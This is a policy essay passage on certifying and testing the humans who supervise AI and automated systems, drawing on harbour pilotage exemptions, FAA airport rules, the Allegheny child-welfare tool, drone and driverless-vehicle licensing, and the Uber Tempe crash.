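Knowledge of the place covers its physical features, such as a steep street or a camera that faces the afternoon sun. Knowledge of the population and its data covers whom the system judges and how staff record information about them. For example, if clerks at one office type a zero when they mean "unknown", a model may treat the zero as an actual value. Knowledge of procedures and contacts includes who can suspend the system and what to do while it is suspended. The remaining kind is knowledge of how the system has failed at that site.

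| Kind | What a briefing can cover | What takes time on site |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Maps, speed limits, tide tables | Recognising from a partial view that something is out of the ordinary |
| Population and data | How common each condition is, what each field in the records means | Noticing that an entry doesn't fit the person it describes |
| Procedures and contacts | Who has authority to stop the system, and their phone number | Knowing who really answers at night, and how much evidence they want |
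| Record of failure | A list of known faults, if anyone keeps one | Recognising a known fault in a new form |

A briefing is enough if a colleague could write the local knowledge down and the supervisor would have time to read it. Someone reviewing loan applications, for example, can look up what a code means. But a remote assistant who has ten seconds to respond to a robotaxi doesn't have time to look up how the local fire department closes a street, so the assistant needs practice even though the information would fit on a card.

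The record of a system's failures at a site should be easy to pass on, but only if the deployer logs the errors that supervisors catch. Otherwise only the people on shift remember those errors, and the record is lost when they leave. A site that has just adopted the system has no such record, so someone who has worked there for ten years knows its patients or its streets but no more about the system than a newcomer does. A major software update can put experienced supervisors back in that position.

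### Ships' captains and harbour pilots

Harbour pilots are local experts who board ships to guide them in and out of port. Many ports require larger ships to take a pilot, but an officer who knows the waters can apply for a pilotage exemption certificate to navigate without one. The officer already has a general qualification and knows the ship, so the certificate mainly has to establish local knowledge.

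In Britain, *Pilotage Functions of Competent Harbour Authorities*, part of the Pilotage Act 1987, obliges a harbour authority to grant a pilotage exemption certificate to a ship's officer whose "skill, experience and local knowledge" it judges sufficient. The certificate covers named ships in the harbour, or in a named part of it, for up to a year. The authority may not require more than the harbour's dangers justify, or more than it requires of its own pilots. Without this limit, a port that earns fees from pilotage might be tempted to refuse capable captains. An employer that certifies its own supervisors has the opposite temptation, to pass people who are not capable.

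At Milford Haven, a Welsh port with several oil and gas terminals, the number of supervised trips an officer needs depends on the berth and the length of the ship, according to Milford Haven Port Authority's *Pilotage Exemption Certificate Requirement* (2025). For the South Hook gas terminal, an officer of a ship between 50 and 130 metres long needs three trips in and three out. The number rises to six each way for ships of up to 150 metres, ten for up to 190 metres and 20 for anything longer. For all but the shortest ships, at least half the trips must be in darkness. A pilot supervises the trips, although an officer who already holds a certificate can supervise some of them.

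First-time applicants must make at least six trips each way in the year before the examination, and must direct the manoeuvre rather than watch it. They must also visit the port's control room, train for emergencies on a simulator, and pass an oral examination on tides, buoys, local byelaws and what to do if the ship loses power.

Milford Haven gives some credit for knowledge of a neighbouring berth. For the shortest ships, an officer certified for one of the Puma Energy berths needs only one trip each way, instead of three, to add the other two. A hospital could similarly require fewer observed cases from a radiologist who already supervises the same AI tool in another department.

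Ports elsewhere have similar requirements. Western Australia's Department of Transport and Major Infrastructure requires a local-knowledge examination and at least three trips in each direction through the pilotage area. Port Authority of New South Wales' *Marine Pilot Exemption Certificate* describes a certificate that names the captain, the ship and the berths the ship normally uses. The Norwegian Coastal Administration issues three classes of certificate, partly because some channels are more dangerous than others.

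Counting trips measures exposure, which is not the same as skill. National Academies Press' *Minding the Helm* criticised the American federal pilotage system for requiring candidates to repeat the route and pass a knowledge test without testing practical piloting or requiring training in emergency shiphandling. A captain could make 20 trips without ever having to deal with an engine failure.

### Do the certificates keep ships safe?

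Norway counts accidents separately for ships with a pilot and ships whose officer holds a certificate. The table uses Statistics Norway's counts for 2014 to 2016, and earlier counts from *Ship accidents on sailings with required pilotage by type of pilotage fulfilment* and *Fewer voyages with pilot on board*.

| Period | Certificate holders | Per 10,000 voyages | Pilots | Per 10,000 voyages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
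| 2012–13 | 31 accidents in 114,667 voyages | 2.7 | 12 accidents in 88,295 voyages | 1.4 |
| 2014–16 | 25 accidents in 217,197 voyages | 1.2 | 22 accidents in 125,284 voyages | 1.8 |
| All five years | 56 accidents in 331,864 voyages | 1.7 | 34 accidents in 213,579 voyages | 1.6 |

Pilots had the better record in the first two years and certificate holders in the next three. Over all five years there was almost no difference. The figures are not adjusted for the type of ship or the difficulty of the route, and captains who choose to get a certificate probably sail the same waters regularly.

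Even a fair comparison would not show how much local knowledge matters, because both groups have had to prove that they have it. The Norwegian authorities also grant one-off exemptions to ships with neither a pilot nor a certificate holder. These ships had no accidents between 2014 and 2016, but they made only 4,921 voyages. At the pilots' accident rate for those years, we would expect fewer than one accident in that many voyages.

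Artuso, Coleman and colleagues' *Study on Pilotage Exemption Certificates* (2012) compared accident rates in eight European countries. It found an average of 0.18 accidents per 1,000 exempted voyages and 0.24 per 1,000 voyages with a pilot. There was no clear pattern, and countries report accidents differently.

National authorities disagreed about the certificates when consulted. Spain called them "a crack in the chain of port safety" and complained that captains do not know the ports. Sweden pointed out that a ship's officers are the experts on that ship. The Irish port of Waterford worried that a captain tired from sleeping badly at sea might also have to do the pilot's job.

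### Airports that need extra qualification

American airline captains can fly to most airports after a briefing. The eCFR's *Pilot in command qualification* requires the airline to give them current information on subjects such as the weather there, and to make sure they know how to use it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps a list of special airports that require more than a briefing because of surrounding mountains, obstacles or complicated approaches. It added Kathmandu in 2015, according to the FAA's *N 8900.304* (2015).

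For these airports, eCFR's *Pilot in command airport qualification* requires either that the captain or co-pilot has landed and taken off there as a member of the flight crew in the past 12 months, or that the captain has qualified by studying approved pictures of the airport. Neither is necessary if the cloud is high enough and visibility is at least three miles.

By making an exception for good weather, the rule treats local knowledge as a substitute for being able to see. It also lets the co-pilot's experience count for the captain, so only one of them needs local knowledge.

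Someone needs 40 trips to qualify to bring a 200-metre ship to South Hook without a pilot, while an airline captain can qualify for Kathmandu using pictures. Part of the difference is probably that airliners follow published approach procedures, while a ship's path depends on currents and on how its hull responds. The rule does not require airlines to compare how often captains make mistakes when they have only seen the pictures and when they have flown there, though that comparison would be useful.

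### Why an AI system's accuracy varies between sites

The same tool's warnings can be right much more often at one site than at another. In an invented example, a tool flags 90 per cent of the scans that show a disease and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those that don't. At a specialist clinic, where one patient in ten has the disease, 1,000 scans produce 90 correct flags and 90 false ones, so half the flags are right. At a screening centre, where one patient in 100 has it, 1,000 scans produce nine correct flags and 99 false ones, so only one flag in 12 is right. A radiologist who moved from the clinic to the centre without adjusting would send many healthy people for further tests, but a five-minute briefing is enough to explain this difference.

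The tool itself can also perform worse at a new site, because the patients, equipment or record-keeping differ from those its developer used. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis warning that Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, had supplied to hundreds of hospitals. At their hospital it missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, a much worse result than Epic's own figures had suggested. An overseer who had learned about the tool only from the vendor would have been too confident that patients without a warning did not have sepsis.

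Some faults arise entirely at one site. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a database error fed wrong values into an otherwise working model, and researchers studied how the staff coped.

### How child-welfare staff handled wrong scores

When someone phones Allegheny County to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. From August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool also gave the worker a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. The score reflects the risk that someone will report the child again or that the authorities will remove the child from home. If the risk of removal is high enough, the tool marks the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

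The county later discovered that its database had sometimes sent the tool zeros in place of real values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the scores they saw. The data covered 11,802 reports in which the worker had a real choice.

Workers investigated 66 per cent of the cases marked as mandatory and 57 per cent of those marked by mistake. They corrected the mistakes only modestly, since they still investigated most of the wrongly marked cases. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The investigators' findings support these decisions. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated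 families they visited, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

The workers do not appear to have known about the fault. They could listen to the caller and read the original records, and they had learned to interpret those records before the tool existed. The study is good evidence for giving supervisors independent information and teaching them to use it. It is weaker evidence for the value of local knowledge itself, because a capable worker from another county might have done as well after a week of learning what the fields meant. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether recruits who have always worked with the score would catch as many errors, but a retrospective study cannot test this.

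*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses the same county's records to compare the workers with the tool alone. If the county had investigated every child the tool rated high-risk, it would have investigated 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers who used the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, a gap of 7.1 points.

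These figures correct the team's original paper, which reported gaps of 20 and 9 points before the county supplied better data. The main finding held, but the tool alone, which had seemed 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, now seemed 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim to know which is better.

Their figures also allow a less flattering reading of the workers. Before the county introduced the tool, it investigated 50.5 per cent of Black children and 42.7 per cent of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. The gap was similar afterwards, so the staff may have corrected a skewed score or may partly have carried on as before. They did take some account of the score, since De-Arteaga and colleagues found that decisions followed it more closely once workers could see it. But we cannot tell from the size of the gap how much of the correction came from knowing the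 families and how much from habit.

### When local experience misleads

Local habits can be biased. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. One explanation the paper offers is that the score led workers to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-risk children rather than with a stereotype. The outside information improved on local judgement, at least for low-risk children.

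The result doesn't contradict the Allegheny studies, since a tool can be more skewed than the staff overall and still correct them in some cases. But it does mean a certifier should not accept every local override as expertise. If a veteran says that families on a certain estate always look worse on paper than they are, the certifier could check what later happened to the families whose scores the veteran overrode. Some supervisors might resemble the judges who, in research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, overrode low-risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

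Familiarity can also lead people to drop a precaution. The Pilot's *Dangers of pilotage deregulation* describes the grounding of the container ship *Godafoss* in Norway. The captain and the pilot agreed that the pilot could leave early, and the ship ran aground soon afterwards with the captain alone in the wheelhouse. People in the district had debated whether pilots should be free to leave early in good conditions if the captain knew the waters well, and the pilotage authority decided to allow it. One accident is thin evidence, and *The Pilot* is a magazine for pilots, who have an interest in staying aboard, but the lapse is the kind that learned carelessness would produce.

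Local knowledge can also lead supervisors to reject correct outputs. People who see an algorithm repeat a mistake tend to rely on it less, according to experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues review. A radiologist who remembers that a tool once misread images from an old portable scanner might keep rejecting its correct results from that scanner after the vendor has fixed the problem. A test of local knowledge should therefore include some correct outputs that look like old failures.

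### A generalist and a veteran

Suppose a generalist trained in how AI systems fail catches 80 per cent of generic errors, which could happen anywhere, but only 40 per cent of errors specific to the site. Suppose also that a local veteran catches 50 per cent of the generic errors and 90 per cent of the local ones.

If *g* is the share of errors that are generic, the generalist catches 0.8*g* + 0.4(1 − *g*) of all errors and the veteran catches 0.5*g* + 0.9(1 − *g*). The generalist catches more errors only if *g* is above 62.5 per cent. The threshold is above half because the veteran's 50-point lead on local errors is larger than the generalist's 30-point lead on generic ones.

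Training either candidate changes how common generic errors must be for the generalist to be the better choice. If a briefing on the site's known faults raised the generalist's score on local errors from 40 to 70 per cent, the generalist would be better whenever more than 40 per cent of errors were generic. If a course on AI failures instead raised the veteran's score on generic errors from 50 to 70 per cent, the generalist would be better only above about 83 per cent. An employer should therefore ask which of the two would be cheaper to teach before deciding which to hire. When most of the local knowledge fits into a briefing, the generalist will often be cheaper to teach.

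The harm from each kind of error also matters. If a missed local error did three times as much damage as a missed generic one, the generalist would again be the safer choice only where more than 83 per cent of errors were generic.

### Offsetting, minimums and pairs

A certifier could let one strength offset the other by averaging the two scores. With equal weights, the veteran gets 70 and the generalist 60, so a pass mark of 65 would admit only the veteran. That is the right result at a site where half the errors are generic, but it excludes the better candidate where four-fifths of them are. The weights have to match the mix of errors at the site, so someone must count the errors first.

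The alternative is to set a minimum for each score. If the minimum were 60, both candidates would fail, but an all-rounder who caught 65 per cent of each kind of error would pass. The table shows the percentage of all errors that each person would catch, and the percentage that the generalist and veteran would catch together if both checked every output and missed errors independently.

| Share of errors that are generic | Generalist | Veteran | All-rounder | Generalist and veteran together |
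|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72 | 58 | 65 | 91 |
| 62.5% | 65 | 65 | 65 | 92 |
| 50% | 60 | 70 | 65 | 92 |
| 20% | 48 | 82 | 65 | 93 |

The all-rounder is never the best of the three individuals, so requiring a minimum on each score can mean catching fewer errors. But it also protects the deployer against misjudging the mix of errors. That protection is worth having when a site is new and nobody knows how the system will fail there, or when one kind of error could kill someone.

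Milford Haven has used both methods. A first certificate requires both the trips and the examination, and doing very well in one doesn't make up for missing the other. But an officer who has made too few trips in the past year can still renew the certificate by passing a further examination. European train drivers and air traffic controllers must also meet a local minimum, through their route certificates and unit endorsements.

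For a supervisor who works alone under time pressure, a modest minimum for each kind of knowledge seems sensible, with a weighted score to choose among those who pass. If the minimum were 45 in the example, the veteran would qualify, and the generalist would need to study more about the local setting. The local minimum can be lower, or dropped, if the supervisor has time to ask a colleague.

Pairing the two people catches more errors than either would alone, whatever the mix of errors, because their weaknesses differ. Similarly, one pilot's experience of a special airport can serve the whole crew. In an even mix of errors, this pair would catch 92 per cent, while two generalists would catch 80 per cent even if they missed errors independently. The AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a biometric match but does not require them to have different backgrounds, so a deployer could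 comply with two people who make the same mistakes.

The figures for the pair are optimistic. If every error that fools the better reviewer also fools the other, the pair catches only what the better reviewer would catch alone, which is 85 per cent in an even mix. Each may also check less carefully because the other is checking. If each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct outputs, the pair could reject nearly 10 per cent. The pair also costs twice as much in wages as one reviewer.

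Having the generalist work alone and call the veteran when something looks odd would miss the errors that matter most here, though it would be cheaper. The generalist doesn't notice 60 per cent of local errors and so wouldn't know to call about them. A deployer that can't afford permanent pairs could pair people for the generalist's first few months at a site and have them write down every local error that only the veteran caught.

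## Should the organisation be licensed instead of the person?

A deployer decides whether its supervisors work in pairs, how long their shifts last, how many vehicles or cases each handles, what their screens show and whether they may stop the system. A personal certificate doesn't control these decisions, but a company licence might, because the regulator can withhold it. However, a company licence gives a supervisor no standing to refuse a dangerous instruction, so the riskier jobs probably need both the licence and personal certificates.

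Staffing can greatly affect how long requests wait. Suppose a remote assistant takes a minute, on average, to settle a request. If requests arrive at random and keep the assistant busy for a fraction *ρ* of the time, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) minutes before the assistant starts on each one. The wait is one minute with 30 requests an hour and nine minutes with 54. The assistant is equally competent in both cases, and nobody could have predicted the difference from an examination, because it comes from the number of people on shift.

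### The American drone proposal

Most commercial drone pilots in the United States fly under Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's rules, which requires a personal certificate and normally requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight. Flying it out of sight requires a waiver. According to DroneLife, the individual pilot bears all the responsibility under Part 107, even when flying for a company, so a waiver for a whole company's operations has to be in one person's name.

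In August 2025 the FAA proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says a company would need a permit for lower-risk work or a certificate for higher-risk work, such as flying a large fleet. A company with a certificate would have to appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety and staff training, and flight coordinators, who oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the rule would set knowledge and training requirements for both jobs, but Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* says each company would define the training itself.

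The government would still run individual security checks on these people, which could include a terrorism watchlist, immigration status and fingerprints. A flight coordinator might therefore need federal clearance to monitor a delivery drone without having to pass a federal test of whether they can tell that the drone is in trouble.

The FAA's main reason is automation. In a passage of its proposal quoted by the drone news site DroneXL (2025), the agency argues that the pilot of a crewed aircraft is responsible for its safety from the flight deck, and that growing autonomy changes the pilot's role. Coordinators would give high-level commands through the drone's software instead of controlling it directly, according to DLA Piper (2025), so a flying test would assess a skill they could not use.

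But the existing Part 107 certificate doesn't require a flying test. Applicants take a written exam on subjects such as airspace and weather, and this knowledge still matters to someone deciding whether to call a drone back before a storm. The FAA's argument is also looser than the nuclear regulator's test of whether safety relies on the operator. If flight coordinators must sometimes intervene to keep a flight safe, safety relies on them to some extent.

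The case for licensing the company is stronger on workload. The FAA would evaluate each proposal to fly several drones at once individually. No personal certificate could establish how many drones one coordinator can watch, because that depends on how often the drones need help and how clearly the software shows when they do. A company also has a safety record that a regulator can examine. DLA Piper reports that industry associations asked for a quicker route to approval for companies that have flown safely under waivers.

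### Objections from pilots

Pilot Institute, an online school for pilots, compared flight coordinators with aircraft dispatchers, who plan and monitor airline flights from the ground. Dispatchers do not fly the aircraft either, yet they need a federal certificate and 200 hours of training, according to DroneXL (2025). The school warned that companies could provide only minimal training, and asked the FAA to require a Part 107 certificate with an additional rating and a written examination. It has a financial interest because it sells courses for such examinations, but the comparison is a good one because it shows that the FAA already certifies people for judgement alone.

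A counter-proposal in DroneXL (2025) would drop the operations supervisor and flight coordinator for simple, low-risk flights and make a certified remote pilot the only required member of staff. This makes sense for a surveying business with one employee, where moving responsibility from the person to the company changes little except the paperwork.

Pilots' associations also oppose lighter training and oversight, but they have other complaints, including drones' right of way over some crewed aircraft. Daleo reports in *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* that the FAA received more than a million comments on the whole proposal.

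An opinion piece in Commercial UAV News calls the new approach a step towards self-regulation and compares it with the treatment of banks before 2008. That criticism seems too harsh for companies that need a certificate, since the FAA would review their training programmes and could suspend a company whose staff fell short. It is fairer for companies that need only a permit, whose staff would have to meet basic training standards but would face much less scrutiny. In either case the FAA needs enough inspectors. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, warns that routine long-distance flights without enough inspection capacity could undermine public confidence.

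The FAA had not issued the final rule by 3 December 2026, four days before its statutory deadline. AVweb reported that the White House office that reviews federal regulations had held the draft since 10 July. The final rule may treat flight coordinators differently.

### Britain's licensed operator

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a licensed operator to oversee every journey on which nobody in the vehicle can be required to take over. Mondaq distinguishes this operator from the "authorised self-driving entity", the organisation responsible for the driving technology. If a driverless lorry meets something it cannot handle and stops between depots, the operator is responsible for what happens next. The operator's licence is also separate from the permits that Britain issues for driverless passenger services.

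The Act leaves the detailed conditions of the licence to regulations. The Law Commissions, the law-reform bodies whose 2022 report led to the Act, suggested during their review that a company should present a safety case covering, for example, how it trains its remote staff and keeps them attentive. That would make competence the company's duty, much as Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act does, except that a British company could lose its licence.

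Even if the company is licensed, someone in it must decide whether a particular vehicle is fit to set off. Mondaq asks who this will be. Conventional British haulage offers a partial answer. A company that carries other people's goods in heavy lorries needs an operator's licence, and to get one it must have a transport manager who holds a personal certificate of professional competence, usually earned by examination. The traffic commissioners, who regulate haulage, can revoke the company's licence and can also disqualify the manager from doing the job anywhere else.

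The operations supervisor in the American drone proposal would have much the same job as the transport manager, but without the certificate. A robotaxi company could have a certified head of remote assistance even if its assistants had no state permits. This would cost little, since each company would need only one or two such people, and the regulator could hold them to account without shutting down the fleet.

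| Work | The company needs | Individuals need |
|---|---|---|
| US drones within sight (Part 107) | No comparable licence | Remote pilot certificate |
| US drones beyond sight (Part 108, proposed) | Permit or certificate | Training and security checks, but no pilot's certificate |
| US airlines | Operating certificate | Pilot's or dispatcher's certificate |
| British heavy lorries, carrying for others | Operator's licence | Transport manager's certificate; driver's licence |
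| British journeys with nobody to take over | Operator's licence | Depends on regulations under the 2024 Act |

### The crash in Tempe

The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, is a hard case for both kinds of licence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash to determine its probable cause, not to assign legal blame.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash. The car was driving itself at 45 mph at night when a woman began to cross the road with a bicycle. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until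 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. The system relied on the operator to take control.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

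The NTSB also ruled out her driving licence, her experience, her knowledge of the automated system, fatigue and intoxication as factors. An examination on how the system fails would therefore probably not have disqualified her. She needed to keep watching through a long, uneventful drive. The NTSB calls her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from trusting a system that usually works.

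Uber had made that loss more likely. Less than five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, while rivals such as Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). It had fitted a camera facing the operator but rarely used the recordings to check whether operators followed the rules. It had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The unit that ran the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time.

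A licensing authority could have required the second operator and the live monitoring before the first test drive. Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for such tests. The NTSB recommended that it create one, in which companies would submit a plan for managing inattentive operators and a group of experts would review it. This is the best evidence from the Uber case for licensing the organisation. But a licence would have done little good if Uber could have obtained it by describing its cameras, without showing that anyone looked at the footage.

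Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Elish's argument about blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, calls the person in such a position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator can similarly take the blame for a failure and so protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The operator is nearest to the accident and usually the easiest person to accuse of a mistake, even if they had little control over the system.

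One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the indicator light in the control room showed only that it had received a signal to close. The operators misread the valve's state, and investigators and the press at first put much of the blame on them. Another example is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots then mishandled the aircraft. Elish connects their mistakes with years of automation that had left pilots little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

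Elish's argument fits Tempe only in part. Vasquez had working brakes and a steering wheel, which gave her what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and she chose to play the show. But her employer, like those of Elish's operators, gave her a task at which people predictably fail, and then removed the colleague who might have noticed. Even if she deserved some punishment, one can still find it odd that the law punished nobody who designed the job.

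A certificate could make this worse. After an accident, a company could use the supervisor's certificate as proof that it had put a competent person in charge, which would direct attention to what that person did on the day. This is a reason to word certificates carefully, but abolishing them would not solve the problem. Arizona did not license people for Vasquez's job, and prosecutors charged her anyway. The drone proposal would require companies to record the names of the staff assigned to each flight, so an investigator would know which flight coordinator to blame even though the FAA had never certified any flight coordinators.

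Anyone worried about misplaced blame should therefore consider liability as well as licensing. If a company is liable for its supervisors' errors unless it can show that it staffed the job properly, it has less to gain from blaming one of them.

### What a personal certificate adds

Employees normally owe their duties to their employer. A certificate from a public authority can add duties that the employer cannot waive. An American airline dispatcher, for example, shares responsibility with the captain for planning, delaying and releasing a flight, and the flight cannot leave without a dispatcher's authorisation. If a manager wants it to leave in bad weather, the dispatcher can reply that releasing it would break federal rules and put their certificate at risk. The manager can ask another dispatcher, but that dispatcher has the same duty and could also lose their certificate.

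A flight coordinator under the drone proposal might have just as good a reason to keep a drone on the ground. The company's procedures might even allow it, but the company writes them and can change them, and a coordinator who objects has no status independent of the company to rely on. The same is true of a Waymo agent, whose certification comes from Waymo.

This argument rests on legal duties and incentives, and it would be useful to measure how often certified staff refuse instructions that uncertified staff would follow. Certification probably does little to encourage refusal where the employer can easily retaliate, and it does nothing if it gives the holder duties without authority. For example, a remote assistant who had to guarantee the safety of every journey, but could not stop a car or ask for a smaller workload, would be in the position Elish describes.

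A personal certificate also gives the regulator a smaller penalty that it can impose quickly. Suspending a company's licence could take thousands of vehicles off the road and strand their passengers, so a regulator may hesitate to do it over one careless supervisor. But because suspending individuals is much easier, a regulator might do it repeatedly and never act against a company whose shifts are too long. To prevent this, it could treat every second or third suspension at one company as grounds for inspecting the company's operations.

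Giving every supervisor such a certificate would be expensive, and most don't need one. It matters most for people who can hold back a launch, stop a service or refuse to deploy an update, because employers are most tempted to overrule these decisions. For the rest, an employer's qualification under a licensed programme may be enough if an outsider checks it, as the American nuclear regulator does with the examinations that some plants will run.

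### Licensing the AI system like a doctor

A third proposal is to license the AI system itself. In 2025, Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed that clinical AI follow something like a doctor's career path. It would show its competence before entering practice, work under supervision at first, stay within a defined scope and remain subject to review. They argue that the existing approval process for medical devices suits products with a narrow, fixed purpose better than AI that can take on many clinical tasks. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would go further in one respect by letting an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, if the FDA had authorised it and the state allowed it.

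Supervised practice is the most useful part of the analogy with doctors, because it produces evidence from real patients before the system works alone. The analogy is weaker on discipline. The threat of losing a licence gives a doctor a reason to be careful, but it can affect software only through the company that makes it. Errors also spread differently, since a badly trained doctor harms their own patients, while a faulty update can reach every hospital that uses the system on the same day.

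Licensing the system would change the human supervisor's job more than remove it. During the probationary period, a doctor would have to check individual decisions, as doctors do in Utah's prescription-renewal trial. Afterwards, the supervisor would mostly handle cases outside the licensed scope and watch for a decline in the system's performance. Few existing medical qualifications test the ability to spot such a decline. Doctors who no longer see routine cases will also get less practice at recognising unusual ones.

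## How is a supervisor tested before being certified?

The most informative way to test a supervisor is to hide known errors among the outputs they would normally check, then count how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they reject. Neither California's rules for remote staff nor FINRA's trading examination requires a test like this, although many airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way.

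### Five ways to test someone

A written exam is the cheapest method and the least like the job. Like FINRA's exams, it can test what candidates know but not whether they would notice a wrong output in live work, partly because they know from an exam question that there is something to notice.

An examiner can use a simulator to produce a dangerous event on demand and time the candidate's response. This is the only safe way to test whether someone can stop a system that is about to hurt people. But candidates in a simulator expect trouble. The Uber operator in Tempe might well have passed a 20-minute simulated drive with a pedestrian in it, because her problem was staying attentive when nothing happened.

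In a review of past cases, the candidate judges the system's real outputs, and the examiner already knows how each case turned out. A hospital could take a few hundred old scans with an AI tool's readings and ask a radiologist to accept or reject each reading. Finding enough wrong readings is difficult. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a set of mammograms with far more cancers than a normal screening programme would find, yet the AI missed only eight of the 95 cancers. At that rate, a hospital would need about 340 cancers to collect 29 that the AI had missed. The examiner also knows only about errors that somebody eventually discovered, so the review cannot show whether a candidate would catch the kind that everyone overlooks.

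During a supervised shift, an experienced colleague watches the candidate handle real outputs on the usual work screens. The colleague can see whether the candidate reads the alerts and copes with interruptions, which a review of old scans would not show. But, like a hospital proctor, the colleague may see too few errors to judge how the candidate handles them.

A tester who can't wait for natural errors can plant some in live work. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammogram cases, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital over nine months. They gave each case a fictitious name and a suitable medical history, and kept it out of the official records. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report learned then that the case was planted. Nobody reported recognising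 one earlier. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine audits.

Planting errors in a candidate's work comes closest to measuring what an issuer wants to know, but the candidate must already be doing live work. An issuer could provisionally authorise the candidate and have a certified colleague recheck everything the candidate accepts. The planted errors must also be harmless. A hospital can withdraw a fake scan before anyone treats a patient because of it, but a robotaxi company can't show a false picture of the road to a remote assistant who is advising a real car. It would have to send the assistant a request from a simulated car.

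### Checklists and empirical tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes ways an auditor might check compliance with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, ranging from checklists to empirical tests. A checklist covers items such as whether the overseer knows about the tendency to overtrust AI, has had adequate training and has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set time, and the tester records whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the outputs they should.

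A checklist is quick, but an organisation could satisfy every item while its overseers catch nothing. It is also hard to know when the list is complete, because Article 14 could justify items on the overseer's skills, the maximum length of a shift and many other details. It is unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check, or whether evidence of a failure should trigger a new one.

Empirical tests are expensive. Langer and colleagues say that the tests require people with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that a result from one setting may not hold in another. Tests may need to be repeated after a software update or a change of staff. A single experiment rarely settles which kind of explanation or alert helps overseers most, so regulators may need high-quality reviews that pool many studies.

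Testing seems to require fewer resources when the aim is to certify one person rather than find the best design. To find out whether a radiologist catches a particular tool's errors, a hospital needs a few dozen errors with known answers and someone to mark the results, not a general theory of explanations.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by starting with a checklist and testing only if its results are unclear. This order seems reasonable for low-risk work. But a checklist with every item ticked is a clear result, so well-trained overseers who catch no errors would never be tested. If a missed error could injure someone, the issuer should test everyone.

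### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a supervisor rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they reject. The table shows why an issuer needs both rates, using the results of a supervisor who rejects all 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are wrong.

| | 20 wrong outputs | 980 correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor rejects | 20 caught | 980 false alarms |
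| Supervisor accepts | 0 missed | 0 correctly accepted |

A supervisor who rejects all 1,000 outputs in a test, 20 of which contain errors, has a detection rate of 100 per cent (20/20). But the false-alarm rate is also 100 per cent (980/980), so the deployer gets no usable output from the system. Overall accuracy is no better as a single measure, because a supervisor who accepted everything would judge 98 per cent of the outputs correctly without catching any errors.

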